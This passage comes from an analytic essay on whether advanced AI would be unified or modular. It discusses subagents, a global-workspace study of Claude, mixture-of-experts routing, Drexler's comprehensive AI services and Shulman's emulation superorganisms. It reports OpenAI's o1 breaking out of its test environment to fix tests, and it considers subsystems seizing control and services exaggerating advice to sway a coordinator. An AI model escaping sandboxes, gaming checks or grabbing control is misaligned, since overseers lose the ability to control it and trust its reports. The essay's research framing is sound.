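Kaj Sotala, a researcher who has written at length about minds as collections of subagents, bases a similar argument on physical limits. He accepts that training might remove outright contradictions between a system's parts, but he thinks separate subsystems for nanotechnology and social reasoning will remain more efficient than a merged one.

Sotala's main example is how long people take to make unfamiliar decisions. The relevant information is stored in separate memory networks, and one hypothesis is that these networks have to take turns because only a few pathways carry the information to the neurons that weigh the evidence. Computers have a related problem because only so much memory and processing fits in one place. If a thousand memory stores each need a millisecond on a single channel, consulting them all takes a second. If each store first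 checks locally whether it has anything useful to send, and only ten do, the channel is busy for a hundredth of a second. Sotala concludes that any mind with many memories and considerations will do better running many lines of thought in parallel than forcing everything through one bottleneck.

An objector asked how this differs from one agent that uses tools. A biologist who uses the program AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape is still one agent. Similarly, a central planner could hold the goal and give its subordinates tasks too small to require planning. The objector conceded that this design might be less efficient than a system of more independent parts, but thought it might keep its goal more stable.

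Sotala uses "subagent" for any memory network that contributes its own perspective, even one that never chooses an action. His argument from bottlenecks is therefore a good reason to expect separate modules, but a weaker reason to expect those modules to have their own aims. The argument would be stronger for a larger system, because its central planner would be farther from most of what the system knew.

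Sotala also answered people who think internal conflict would prevent any sufficiently complex AI from pursuing one goal. He called the problem real, but pointed out that people and organisations mostly manage to act as if they had unified goals. People also differ in how unified they are, and he thinks therapy and some kinds of meditation can make them more so. This suggests that a designer could build something with the same effect into an AI. Some human inconsistency may be useful. If a group punishes a belief, its members benefit from suppressing the belief in public and keeping it in private. An AI trained on a single goal would have no such incentive, although one trained among competing agents might.

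He was less confident about how a system would decide which part gets priority. The right balance depends on the environment, so he expected designers to find it by trial and error. The system could also have trouble correcting its own mistakes. If a subsystem for nanotechnology gets most of the processing time and spends it on useless theoretical details, the other subsystems can't stop it unless they can change the allocation. But if they can, each has an incentive to take and keep control of the allocation. A B-brain might help by cutting off work that makes no progress, although a subsystem that sought more time would have reason to interfere with the B-brain.

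Sotala therefore thought the first superintelligent AI would probably be too divided to take over the world. This didn't reassure him much, because different developers would keep building new systems until a system succeeded, and an AI can become far more unified than a human. By this reasoning, a mature optimizer would come from a system that succeeded. Even if all its subsystems shared a final goal, a subsystem that wrongly believed its own work was the most important might still try to take control.

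### A shared workspace inside language models

According to global workspace theory, which comes from the study of the brain, many specialised processes work in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes conscious, in the sense that a person can report it and reason with it, when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. The workspace holds very little at a time, so there is competition to enter it.

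Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude, the family of models that their employer, Anthropic, makes. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and at each layer a long list of numbers represents its current state. The researchers measured how much a small change in the state h at layer ℓ and position t affects the final state at the same or a later position t′, and averaged the result over positions and a thousand texts:

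$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The model's last step turns its final state into a score for every word. Combining the average with this step gives each word in the vocabulary a pattern of activity that tends to make the model produce that word at some point. The averaging removes effects peculiar to one text. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the states that a few of these patterns can combine to form.

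The J-space carried steps in the model's reasoning that never appeared in its answer. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model had "spider" in its J-space before it answered 8. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many processes could also use the same content. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps succeeded 76 times, or 101 times when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. They worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words.

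Much of the model's processing bypasses the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When the researchers suppressed most of the J-space's contents, the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. It did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working. The J-space typically has about 25 word patterns active at once and never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's state.

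Another experiment bears on how a model settles conflicts. Researchers fed it sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a blend of two countries' names. In the early layers, the model's state reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, the state was close to one country or the other. As with Minsky's agents, one side prevailed with no sign of an exchange of reasons. However, his principle of noncompromise would often remove both sides, as he thought happens when someone tries to imagine a round square.

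These results support a mixture of the monolithic and modular views. The models have a common format that many processes can use, which is more unity than Minsky expected among the agents of a brain. But most of the models' processing takes place outside that format, and it is not clear that this processing resembles a society. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that it divides into self-contained modules, and nothing in the experiments suggests that parts of the models have their own aims.

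The method misses concepts that don't correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary. Anthropic was also studying its own models, although it invited outside comment. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the study changed partly in response to their questions.

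The study also weakens one reason for expecting a mind's parts to be unable to use each other's signals. The J-space emerged without being designed, through training that adjusts a network piece by piece much as evolution adjusts a brain, so a series of small adjustments can produce parts with a common format. However, all the parts of a language model train together and exchange signals within a fraction of a second. Modules in different star systems could use a common format set in advance, but they couldn't share a workspace in this sense, because signals between them would take years to arrive.

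## Mixture-of-experts models

Gurnee and colleagues had no evidence that the processing inside Claude divides into self-contained modules, but engineers can design a model to have them. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) calls this architecture the dominant choice for scaling up language models. Measurements only partly support the idea, suggested by the name, that each expert handles its own subject.

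### How a layer chooses its experts

In each layer of an ordinary language model, one large network transforms x, the list of numbers that represents the current token, and all of that network runs for every token. A mixture-of-experts layer has several smaller networks in its place. The router multiplies x by a table of learned weights to give each expert i a score sᵢ. It keeps the k highest scores, converts them into gate weights that add up to 1, and ignores the other experts. The layer's output y is the weighted sum of what the chosen experts produce:

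$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} g_i\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose a layer has four experts, A, B, C and D, and runs the two with the highest scores for each token. For one token, the router gives them scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, so C and D do no computation. The weights of A and B are proportional to e² and e¹, or about 7.39 and 2.72, so A gets 7.39/10.11, or 0.73, and B gets 0.27. If A's output has a 4 in some position and B's has a −2 there, the layer's output has 0.73 × 4 − 0.27 × 2, or about 2.4, in that position. (Some designs calculate the weights over all four experts before dropping any, which would give A 0.61 and B 0.22.) The next layer has its own router and experts, and the next token may go to C and D.

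Nobody assigns subjects to the experts. In most of these models, the experts have the same structure but start with different random weights. Training adjusts the experts and the routers together to improve the whole model's predictions of the next token.

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) observed in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* that a router tends to settle on the same few experts for every input. An expert that the router happens to select more often early on gets more training, which improves it, so the router selects it even more. The neglected experts occupy memory but learn little, so without a correction much of the model's capacity would be wasted. Uneven use also slows the hardware, because different chips hold different experts.

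The remedy is load balancing. Shazeer and colleagues added up each expert's gate weights over a batch of tokens, called the total the expert's importance, I, and added a penalty to the training objective:

$$L = w \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(I)}{\operatorname{Mean}(I)^2}.$$

The researchers set the constant w by hand to determine how much balance matters compared with good predictions. If 100 tokens pass through four experts, the importances add up to 100. The fraction is 0 for an even split of 25 each, 0.12 for a split of 40, 20, 20 and 20, and 1.08 for a split of 70, 10, 10 and 10, so the penalty rises steeply as one expert's share grows. Two experts could still have equal importance if one received a few tokens at high weight and the other received many at low weight. A further penalty therefore evens out the number of tokens per expert, and random noise in the scores helps to spread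 the load.

### From four authors to a trillion parameters

The idea goes back to *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton. In classical mixtures, each expert is a local model for one region of the possible inputs, according to the survey *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026). The mixture was the whole model, but later researchers put mixtures inside larger networks, where each layer can select its own experts. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues showed how much computation this could save.

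One study compared language models that all did about 8 million multiplications and additions per word. A model that always ran all four of its experts did about as well as ordinary models. A model with 4,096 experts that ran only four at a time had 24% lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. The large model that used the least computation also slightly beat the best published result for the same number of passes through the training data, with only 6% of the computation. The extra experts let the model store more of what it had learned without doing more computation per word.

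Current models make the same trade on a far larger scale. Mistral, a French AI company, describes its Large 4 as a mixture-of-experts model. It has 1.05 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), of which 49 billion are active at a time, according to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026), a news report citing the company's documentation. Less than 5% of the model therefore runs for any one token. Mistral (2025) listed 675 billion parameters for its predecessor, Large 3, with 41 billion active. The total grew by 56% from Large 3 to Large 4, while the active part grew by only 20%.

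These percentages are for a single token. Over a long document, the routers may select most of the experts, so the other 95% is still useful. It also has to stay in memory, so the design reduces computation but not memory use.

### What the experts specialise in

Researchers have disagreed about whether experts specialise in subjects, such as biology, or respond mainly to particular words and grammar. Herbst and colleagues think neither description captures the level at which experts work. For every expert in selected layers of three models, they found the 20 passages in which it changed the model's state most, and had a language model propose a one-sentence description of its function. The same language model then used the description to distinguish ten more passages in which the expert was active from ten in which other experts were. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1 on a measure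 that penalises both missed passages and false alarms.

The experts' jobs were often very narrow. One closed brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. Another completed chemical and biological word endings, such as the "amine" in "glutamine". Others handled patent documents, the administrative geography of Iran and the rules of role-playing games.

To check that the descriptions matched the experts' effects, Herbst and colleagues wrote test sentences for 30 experts in a model called OLMoE. For an expert that completes idioms, the test might measure how much it raises the score of "room" in "We need to address the elephant in the room". In most cases, the expert being tested was the largest contributor in its layer or among the top eight. Ranking in the top eight is weak evidence, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so almost any chosen expert that helped at all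 would qualify. The comparison with unrelated sentences is better evidence, because the router did not choose the expert in 80% of those cases.

Labels of this kind are biased towards unusual topics because they come from the passages in which an expert had its greatest effect. An expert that has a large effect on passages about Iranian provinces may mostly process more ordinary text.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked at routine use instead and found much less division of labour. They gave three models questions from a standard multiple-choice exam, grouped its 57 subjects into nine domains, and recorded the average weight the routers assigned to each expert in each domain. In every layer, they looked for experts that ranked near the top in more than 80% of the domains, and kept those whose rank was both high and steady, a group they call a "standing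 committee". Its members tend to handle words such as "which", "suppose" and "the", while technical terms go to a changing set of other experts. *MoE Lens* (2026) also reports that some models rely mainly on a small set of experts and get little from the rest.

In the layers that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the committees had two to five members:

| Model | Experts per layer | Committee's share of the routing weight |
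|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 61–71% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 51–67% |
| OLMoE | 64 | 30–44% |

According to the paper's summary, the committee consistently captures most of the weight, but in these layers of OLMoE it did not. Membership also depended on the settings. When Wang and colleagues set OLMoE to run six experts per token instead of eight, only 39% of the original members remained.

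Wang and colleagues also tested whether the committees matter by blocking them one layer at a time in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to 12% when they blocked the committee in an early layer, 9% in a middle layer and 3% in a late one. After the late-layer block, the model still answered 62% of the questions, but only about 5% of those answers were right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The block probably damaged the model's way of giving answers as well as its knowledge. They did not run a comparison that blocked experts outside the committee that were used as heavily, so blocking any heavily used experts might do as much harm.

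A larger doubt is that, by default, the paper records the routers' choices at the last token of each question, where exam questions in law and chemistry may look much the same. It reports supplementary results on ordinary web text, but its main evidence comes from a single format, and format matters a good deal.

This emerges from Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, who looked inside the experts at individual neurons. A neuron here is one of the small units whose contributions add up to an expert's output. If the router gives a neuron's expert the weight p(t) at token t, the neuron's activity is a(t), and w is the list of numbers through which it affects the output, its importance for a collection of texts is

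$$I = \lVert w \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \bigl(p(t)\,a(t)\bigr)^2}.$$

Zhou and colleagues calculated this in six models for chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. They split the texts on each subject in half and took the most important 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each half. Two halves of the same subject shared 58–74% of these neurons, while different subjects shared 15–24%. Random choice would give about 6%. When one set of texts was multiple-choice and another on the same subject was not, the overlap averaged only 35% over several cut-offs. Some members of a committee that Wang and colleagues found with exam questions may therefore be there because of the exam format rather than the subject.

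The neurons for a subject were concentrated in certain experts, which also held neurons for other subjects. On average, 13–23% of a layer's experts, depending on the model, held an unusually large share of the neurons important to one subject alone. Together those experts contained 66–83% of such neurons, and the routers sent them more text on that subject. This explains how both camps could find evidence for their view. The models do have specialised parts, but those parts don't match the experts that the engineers defined.

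The degree of specialisation also varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared routing for Hebrew and English and found that 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model had a measurable preference for one language, against about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

### Experts that can be removed

Training experts separately can give cleaner boundaries between them. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed *FlexOlmo* to let organisations contribute to one model without sharing their data. They first trained a model on public web text. Each data owner then gets a copy, adds one new expert per layer, and trains only the new experts and their entry in the router. Experts trained separately can still work together because each was trained alongside the same frozen public model.

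Shi and colleagues simulated this with public data. One version combined the public model with experts in mathematics, code and educational text:

| Model | Average over 24 tasks | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 8.1 |
| Mathematics model alone | 42.5 | 50.4 |
| Combined, without the common standard | 38.8 | 19.3 |
| Combined, with the common standard | 46.7 | 51.5 |
| The same, after tuning the router | 47.8 | 50.7 |
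| Trained together, equal computation | 46.3 | 49.4 |
| Trained together, twice the computation | 51.5 | 53.4 |

Experts trained without the common standard diverged too much, and most of the skill in mathematics was lost when Shi and colleagues combined them. With the standard, separate training did slightly better than joint training that used the same amount of computation. Joint training on all the data did better still, but it used twice as much computation. In a larger version with eight experts, removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and changed little else.

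Separability reduces efficiency, at least here. The eight-expert version runs 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters for each token, more than half, whereas Large 4 runs less than a twentieth. But the result suggests that the modules of a mature optimizer could develop far from each other, specialise for a long time and remain compatible, provided that some shared part stayed fixed. The evidence covers only one round of training on text, while the arrangement might have to last for millions of years.

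### How far the comparison with a society goes

A mixture-of-experts model has internal heterogeneity, since its parts differ lastingly in skill and knowledge, but it has little else in common with a society. An expert converts one list of numbers into another whenever the router selects it. It makes no choices, so it is not a subagent. The experts also share a single training objective. Even in FlexOlmo, where they train on different data, every expert learns to predict text.

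The experts in a layer don't debate, because they run side by side without receiving each other's output. The layer adds up their results, so if one expert raises a word's score and another lowers it, the sum falls somewhere between. In Minsky's model, one agent settles a conflict by taking over, whereas here the layer always combines the outputs of the chosen experts, and the rest have no influence. Neither design gives a part information about why another part conflicts with it. The "standing committee" is the set of experts that the routers use most, and it does not deliberate as a group.

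The tendency of busy experts to get busier resembles a prediction in Palladium's argument against singletons, that specialised agencies will grow for their own sake. An expert's role can expand well beyond its usefulness even though the expert has no aims. Adding a penalty term to the training objective was a simple fix, and the experts had no way to resist it. This is reassuring about modules without aims, but it leaves open what would happen with modules that plan, which might have reasons to work around the penalty.

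Equal loads may not be the right target. Wang and colleagues suspect that balancing penalties limit models' performance by forcing work onto peripheral experts. Zhou and colleagues deleted the least important quarter of the neurons in six models, taking more from some experts than from others, and the models kept 91–98% of their average performance. This fits Omohundro's principle that parts doing unequal work should differ in size. A mature optimizer could give its busiest modules more hardware instead of spreading their work across other modules.

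The argument for running only part of a system at a time carries over best to a mature optimizer, because it depends on the resources computation uses and not on how language models learn. A paperclip maximizer designing a furnace has no use for most of what it knows about steering probes, and running the parts that hold that knowledge would use energy that could go into paperclips. The saving is also a reason for the parts to differ, since a thousand identical experts would store no more knowledge than one, and choosing among them would gain nothing. None of this is a reason for the parts to have different goals. A better-designed system might also keep much of its specialised knowledge in plain databases instead of active modules.

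Distance limits how finely such a system can divide its work. Shazeer and colleagues point out that a cluster of chips may compute thousands of times faster than it can move data between chips, so an expert has to do thousands of operations for each number it receives or the network becomes the bottleneck. Delay adds to the problem because a model routes each token to experts again at every layer. The public model in FlexOlmo has 32 layers. If its experts were one light-second away, a little less than the distance to the Moon, each layer would require a two-second round trip, and the signals for a single token would spend 64 seconds in transit. Modules that far apart would need to work on whole problems alone for a long time, so they would have to be much larger and more self-sufficient than the experts in a language model.

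## Drexler's comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed that AI could reach a superintelligent level as a growing collection of services, without anyone building a single superintelligent agent. He called this model comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. The experts in a language model handle one token at a time, while a module closer to what software engineers call a service would work alone on a whole problem, such as predicting whether a new molecule is toxic.

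A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. Services typically deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service takes in a text, returns it in another language and stops. It might use deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it has no reason to acquire more computers or resist being switched off, because neither would improve the translation. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Drexler pointed out that, if this is true, great intelligence can also be combined with a small goal that takes five minutes to achieve.

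Drexler defined general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. In a collection of services, that ability is the service of developing new services. It can be separate from the others because learning and competence are different. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories could still solve those problems. AI developers routinely separate learning from competence when they train a system and release a fixed version.

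### Research that compounds without a self-modifying agent

Drexler thought AI could improve rapidly without the kind of system Omohundro's argument began with, one that considers changing its own software. AI research consists of human tasks, so if AI can gradually automate every human task, it can gradually automate AI research. The work divides into jobs such as inventing training algorithms, designing chips and writing tests, and none of these requires competence at everything.

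Suppose one service designs training algorithms and another designs chips. A better algorithm produces a better chip designer, whose chips let the first service run more experiments. Progress speeds up, although each service builds only other systems. The services that develop services need developers too, but they can develop each other's successors, so Drexler called the regress "loopy, not infinite".

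This separation would suit a mature optimizer, which could shut down most of its development services without changing its mines and furnaces. It would be harder to shut down learning in a single agent that used the same machinery to learn and act without also affecting how it acts.

### How services might design a drug

Drexler sketched a chain of services for engineering design and separately discussed biomedical research. Combining the two suggests how services might produce a drug for an irregular heartbeat. A conversational service questions a doctor about what patients need, such as a tablet that is safe to take with blood thinners. A second service turns the answers into measurable requirements: the molecule must bind to one protein but not to certain others, and it must survive stomach acid.

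The central stage is a loop of proposals and tests. One service might propose 100,000 molecules. A quick simulation of binding narrows these to 1,000, a toxicity predictor narrows them to 50, and a chemistry service finds that 10 are practical to make. Rival services look for reasons each of the 10 might fail, and the results go into a shared library for later projects. Laboratory robots test the remaining molecules, people decide whether to begin trials in patients, and the developers use the trial results to train a better toxicity predictor.

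The toxicity predictor's job ends when it returns a number, so it isn't a subagent. A service that plans laboratory experiments chooses actions, but only towards a limited aim. Drexler was responding to an example by Soares, in which a superintelligence whose only task is to cure cancer might steal resources and kidnap people to experiment on. No service in the chain has curing a disease as its own open-ended goal.

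Something has to send each job to a suitable service. Drexler suggested describing both jobs and services as lists of numbers, so that similar ones lie close together in a "task space". A common measure of closeness between a job q and a service k is the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(q,k)=\frac{q\cdot k}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert}.$$

Real lists would have tens to thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the job is (3, 4) and the toxicity predictor is (4, 3), their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A translation service at (4, −3) scores 0. Choosing a service this way resembles routing in a mixture-of-experts model, except that each choice is for a whole job. If no existing service is close enough, the job goes to a service that develops new ones, which takes longer.

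### The case against a unified agent

Putting all these functions inside one agent wouldn't make them simpler. A single agent that designed drugs would still have to propose molecules, predict their effects and plan experiments, and Drexler argued that hiding those steps inside the agent only makes them harder to inspect. Merging the functions wouldn't save much either, because organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations have little knowledge in common, and someone who manages a chemical company needs only a small part of each. Drexler expected complex services to be "neither atomized nor monolithic", with broad services calling on narrower ones.

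He also cited the mixture-of-experts model of Shazeer and colleagues as evidence that specialisation can emerge by itself. This evidence is weaker than it seemed in 2019, because later measurements found specialised parts whose boundaries did not match those of the experts.

Drexler's argument from efficiency is stronger. A vehicle optimised for racing can't carry forty passengers. Likewise, a design process that tries to save computation will remove abilities that a service doesn't use. Drexler wrote that the optimised parts of an AI development system would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". A mature optimizer would have the same reason to remove unused abilities from its parts.

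Separate services also make independent checks possible. One service can propose a design while another searches it for flaws. Several versions of one superintelligent agent might share so much knowledge and reason so similarly that they overlook the same flaw.

Finally, Drexler denied that a group of rational services must behave as one utility maximizer. A service that acts only once can't contradict itself, so it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions trivially, whatever its task. When agents have different utilities, there is no standard way to combine them, and the group can miss outcomes that all its members would prefer, as the pizza committee did.

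### Why tools might become agents

An older proposal, by the charity researcher Holden Karnofsky, was to build AI as a tool. Google Maps compares routes and displays the best one, and a person decides whether to drive it. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, objected that people want to reach their destination, preferably without driving. Competition would favour systems that act by themselves, because people are slow. Amdahl's law gives the size of the penalty. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

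$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

When human approval takes half the time, p is 0.5, and even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed.

The essay's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. Learning involves choosing which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run next. For example, a clinical trial that analyses results as they arrive can often stop with a fraction of the patients that a fixed plan would need. A short general proof also supports the claim. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so it should never do worse than a tool and will do better whenever actions help.

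As Gwern noted, the proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also leaves out the drawbacks of giving an agent abilities its job doesn't require. More importantly, Drexler never excluded agents. A service that chooses the next dose in a trial is an agent with a bounded task, and the services that improve a system's learning can make many of the choices in Gwern's list. The argument is a good one against forbidding AI systems to act, but it doesn't show that one agent should do everything.

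Bounded tasks can still lead to wider ones. According to *Tools want to become agents*, an AI that has to find the best plan for its owner must consider everything the owner can use, including the AI itself. The best plan for developing a drug quickly might therefore be to put the AI in charge of the laboratory.

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, accepted that services would become superhuman in many areas before any single system did. He thought Drexler underestimated how far the services would converge into something like one goal-directed agent. He also thought the model might describe the early period of AI better than the later period, when AI becomes truly dangerous.

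Money is one reason to expect companies to build agents as well as bounded services. Somebody has to think of each task for a bounded service. A company would pay a great deal for a system that it could tell to increase profits, and that would then choose a disease, develop the drug and open the factory. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another supplement to their book, that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. They also mention OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The task was bounded, but the model didn't keep to the expected methods.

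Drexler thought it possible, even likely, that people would build agents to make as much money as they could, and he expected general agents to appear unless somebody prevented it. But he claimed they would add little to a world that already had comprehensive services. He seems to have underrated the value of initiative, since choosing what to do next is worth paying for even when every task is already available as a service. However, a small coordinating agent could supply the initiative while separate services did the rest, so the commercial argument supports putting an agent at the top more than it supports a monolithic architecture.

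### One general model, many services

The report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2. Its most serious omission was the foundation model, a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Training a separate system from scratch for each job, as readers of the report could easily imagine, would waste a great deal of computation.

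Suppose training a system from scratch costs $10 million per task, while a foundation model costs $2 billion plus $1 million to adapt it to each task. For 100 tasks, separate systems are cheaper, at $1 billion against $2.1 billion. The foundation model becomes cheaper at 223 tasks, and for 1,000 tasks it costs $3 billion against $10 billion. Using a foundation model also affects the pace of automation, because once somebody has paid for the general model, many tasks become cheap to automate at about the same time.

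Foundation models do not eliminate specialisation. A large model costs more to run than a small one, so developers have reason to adapt and compress a model for a routine job such as translation, while a system that managed a company might need as much generality as possible. But services built from the same model will tend to share its flaws. If a proposer and its critic share a base model, the critic may miss the same mistakes the proposer makes, which weakens the case for independent checks.

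Drexler revisited his report four years later. He thought its abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but one technology could now translate, write code and answer medical questions. He argued that general ability makes specialisation easier, because a developer can adapt a general model to a narrow role through further training or instructions. He conceded that language models considerably weakened his argument about complexity by showing how one system could hold many abilities. General agents also looked easier to build than he had thought, but he still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents would be more valuable or safer.

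This defence makes the proposal harder to test. If one model in a thousand roles counts as a thousand services, then CAIS describes how people divide work and no longer predicts separate machinery, so both a monolithic and a modular design could fit it.

The same ambiguity affects current systems. In September 2026, Anthropic described some 30,000 agents running on one internal platform. They are services if each does a limited job for a client and then stops, agents if they choose their own steps towards that job, and copies if they run on the same model with different instructions. All three descriptions could be true at once. The total doesn't show how different the agents are, since they could run on one model or many, and could do thousands of kinds of work or mostly one. It does show that a company can find it useful to run so many agents at once, which fits Drexler's expectation better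 than the image of a single machine doing one thing at a time.

### When the only client is a goal

Drexler wrote about services for human clients. In his model, the open-ended aims belong to whoever uses the services. He noted that organisations or AI agents might eagerly pursue power and resources even when the services they used had no reason to. A paperclip maximizer could be such a client, requesting ore surveys and furnace designs much as a drug company requests toxicity tests.

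If the services were used only to pursue a single open-ended goal, they would be like the organs of one agent. An animal looks for food even though its heart only pumps blood and has no goal of keeping the animal alive. Similarly, a million bounded services could together turn a galaxy into paperclips although none of them had that goal. CAIS is therefore an alternative to a monolithic architecture, but when used this way it is not an alternative to a single agent.

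The services in Drexler's original proposal were separate in large part because their clients were people. People disagree, and they often can't reduce cost, risk and benefit to one scale, so Drexler wanted planning services to give them options to choose from. A paperclip maximizer could rank every option by expected paperclips and would not need services that predict human approval. Rival services could still help test designs, perhaps in something like the market in cognitive modules that Bostrom imagined, but they would no longer represent different interests.

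Some part of the system still has to hold the goal. One controller could hold it and issue tasks, or each region could have a coordinator with its own copy. In either case, most services would work towards a local measure that only approximates the goal. A furnace service that tried to minimise energy per tonne of steel might recommend a design that saves 5% of the energy and halves output. The problem in this case is the coordinator's poor choice of measure, not a drift in values, and the coordinator could correct the measure without meeting resistance. Handing work from one service to another also adds coordination overhead, which experiments on teams of language models have begun to measure.

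Services with fixed jobs and no stake in their own survival are unlikely to become the rival agencies that Palladium predicted. The danger is greater if the system keeps and copies whichever services receive the most requests, because those services would spread whether or not they led to more paperclips. Drexler warned that this kind of selection could produce agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and he saw no clear boundary between agents and other systems.

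Drexler's discussion of advice suggests a partial remedy. Suppose a design would produce 100 extra tonnes of paperclips if the coordinator adopted it, and the chance of adoption is 50%. If the system rewards the design service for expected results, its score is 50. The service could raise its score to 90 without improving the design, by exaggerating the benefits until the chance of adoption reaches 90%. Drexler proposed optimising advice for its results on the condition that the client follows it. The score would then be 100 whatever the chance of adoption, so the service would gain nothing by exaggerating to persuade the coordinator. The coordinator would still have to check that the forecast of 100 tonnes was honest.

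Services of this kind would be heterogeneous, and they could debate. For example, a critic could explain why a furnace would crack, and the proposer could then revise the design. Culture is less likely, because Drexler expected AI systems to learn centrally. If 100,000 self-driving cars each drive for an hour a day, a central developer collects as much experience in a day as a single car would in about 274 years. The developer then sends every car the same upgrade. The cars don't learn directly from one another, and any local habit disappears with the next version. A mature optimizer could do the same with its furnaces on one planet. But a discovery at an ironworks fifty light years from the centre would take at least a century to come back as an upgrade, and neighbouring ironworks might do better to copy it directly.

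## Copies and rented modules: Shulman, Hanson and Bostrom

Software costs almost nothing to copy, which is why a developer can send one upgrade to 100,000 cars. A system could also run as many copies of one capable mind as it needed, instead of building a different service for each job. The most detailed early account of this idea, Shulman's (2010) *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's job. Shulman argued that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members readily sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

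### Copies that accept deletion

People work much better at some times than at others, and they do no work asleep. An operator could save an emulation's state regularly and find the moment when it worked best. For each short job, the operator would start a copy from the state saved at that moment and delete it when the job was done. If a lawyer checks 30 contracts in her best hour and averages 10 an hour over the day, a hundred copies that each run for that best hour will check 3,000 contracts instead of 1,000. Shulman expected this kind of gain for any task that takes less than about an hour. For a longer job, a copy could first learn the background, and the operator could then save its state again and start copies from there to do the rest of the job.

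Deletion also makes it easier to experiment. The operator could teach a million copies in different ways, build the next generation from the best and delete the others. Emulations that cared mainly about themselves would try to escape such treatment, while members of a superorganism would accept it. Shulman thought this would let superorganisms take over an unregulated market, because cheap copying would push wages down to the cost of running an emulation, and even a modest advantage would then be decisive. Retaliation would also deter superorganisms less. If a surprise attack would destroy an enemy completely but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population, ordinary individuals would each face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism could replace its losses by copying the survivors onto new hardware.

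Shulman gives two reasons why a copy of a human being would agree to be deleted. Some people believe that survival is a matter of psychological continuity, so for them, being deleted and restarted from last night's saved state is no worse than forgetting a day. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a teletransporter destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death.

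A mature optimizer wouldn't need any of these beliefs. A module whose only final goal is to maximize the total number of paperclips has reason to keep running only as a means to that goal, so it will accept deletion whenever its replacement would make more paperclips.

### How values drift, and what a reset costs

Copies that start from the same saved state start with the same motives. The operator can put some of them through staged situations and inspect their software, and what it learns applies to all the others. But experience can later change a copy's motives, so Shulman proposes running each copy for a short time and then replacing it with a fresh one. He imagined billions of such copies staffing an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, possibly with one copy to watch each resident.

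Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, examined why software would drift at all. Random hardware errors are easy to control. If three computers perform the same yes-or-no step, and each independently has a 1% chance of error, the chance that a majority vote gives the wrong answer is

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003,$$

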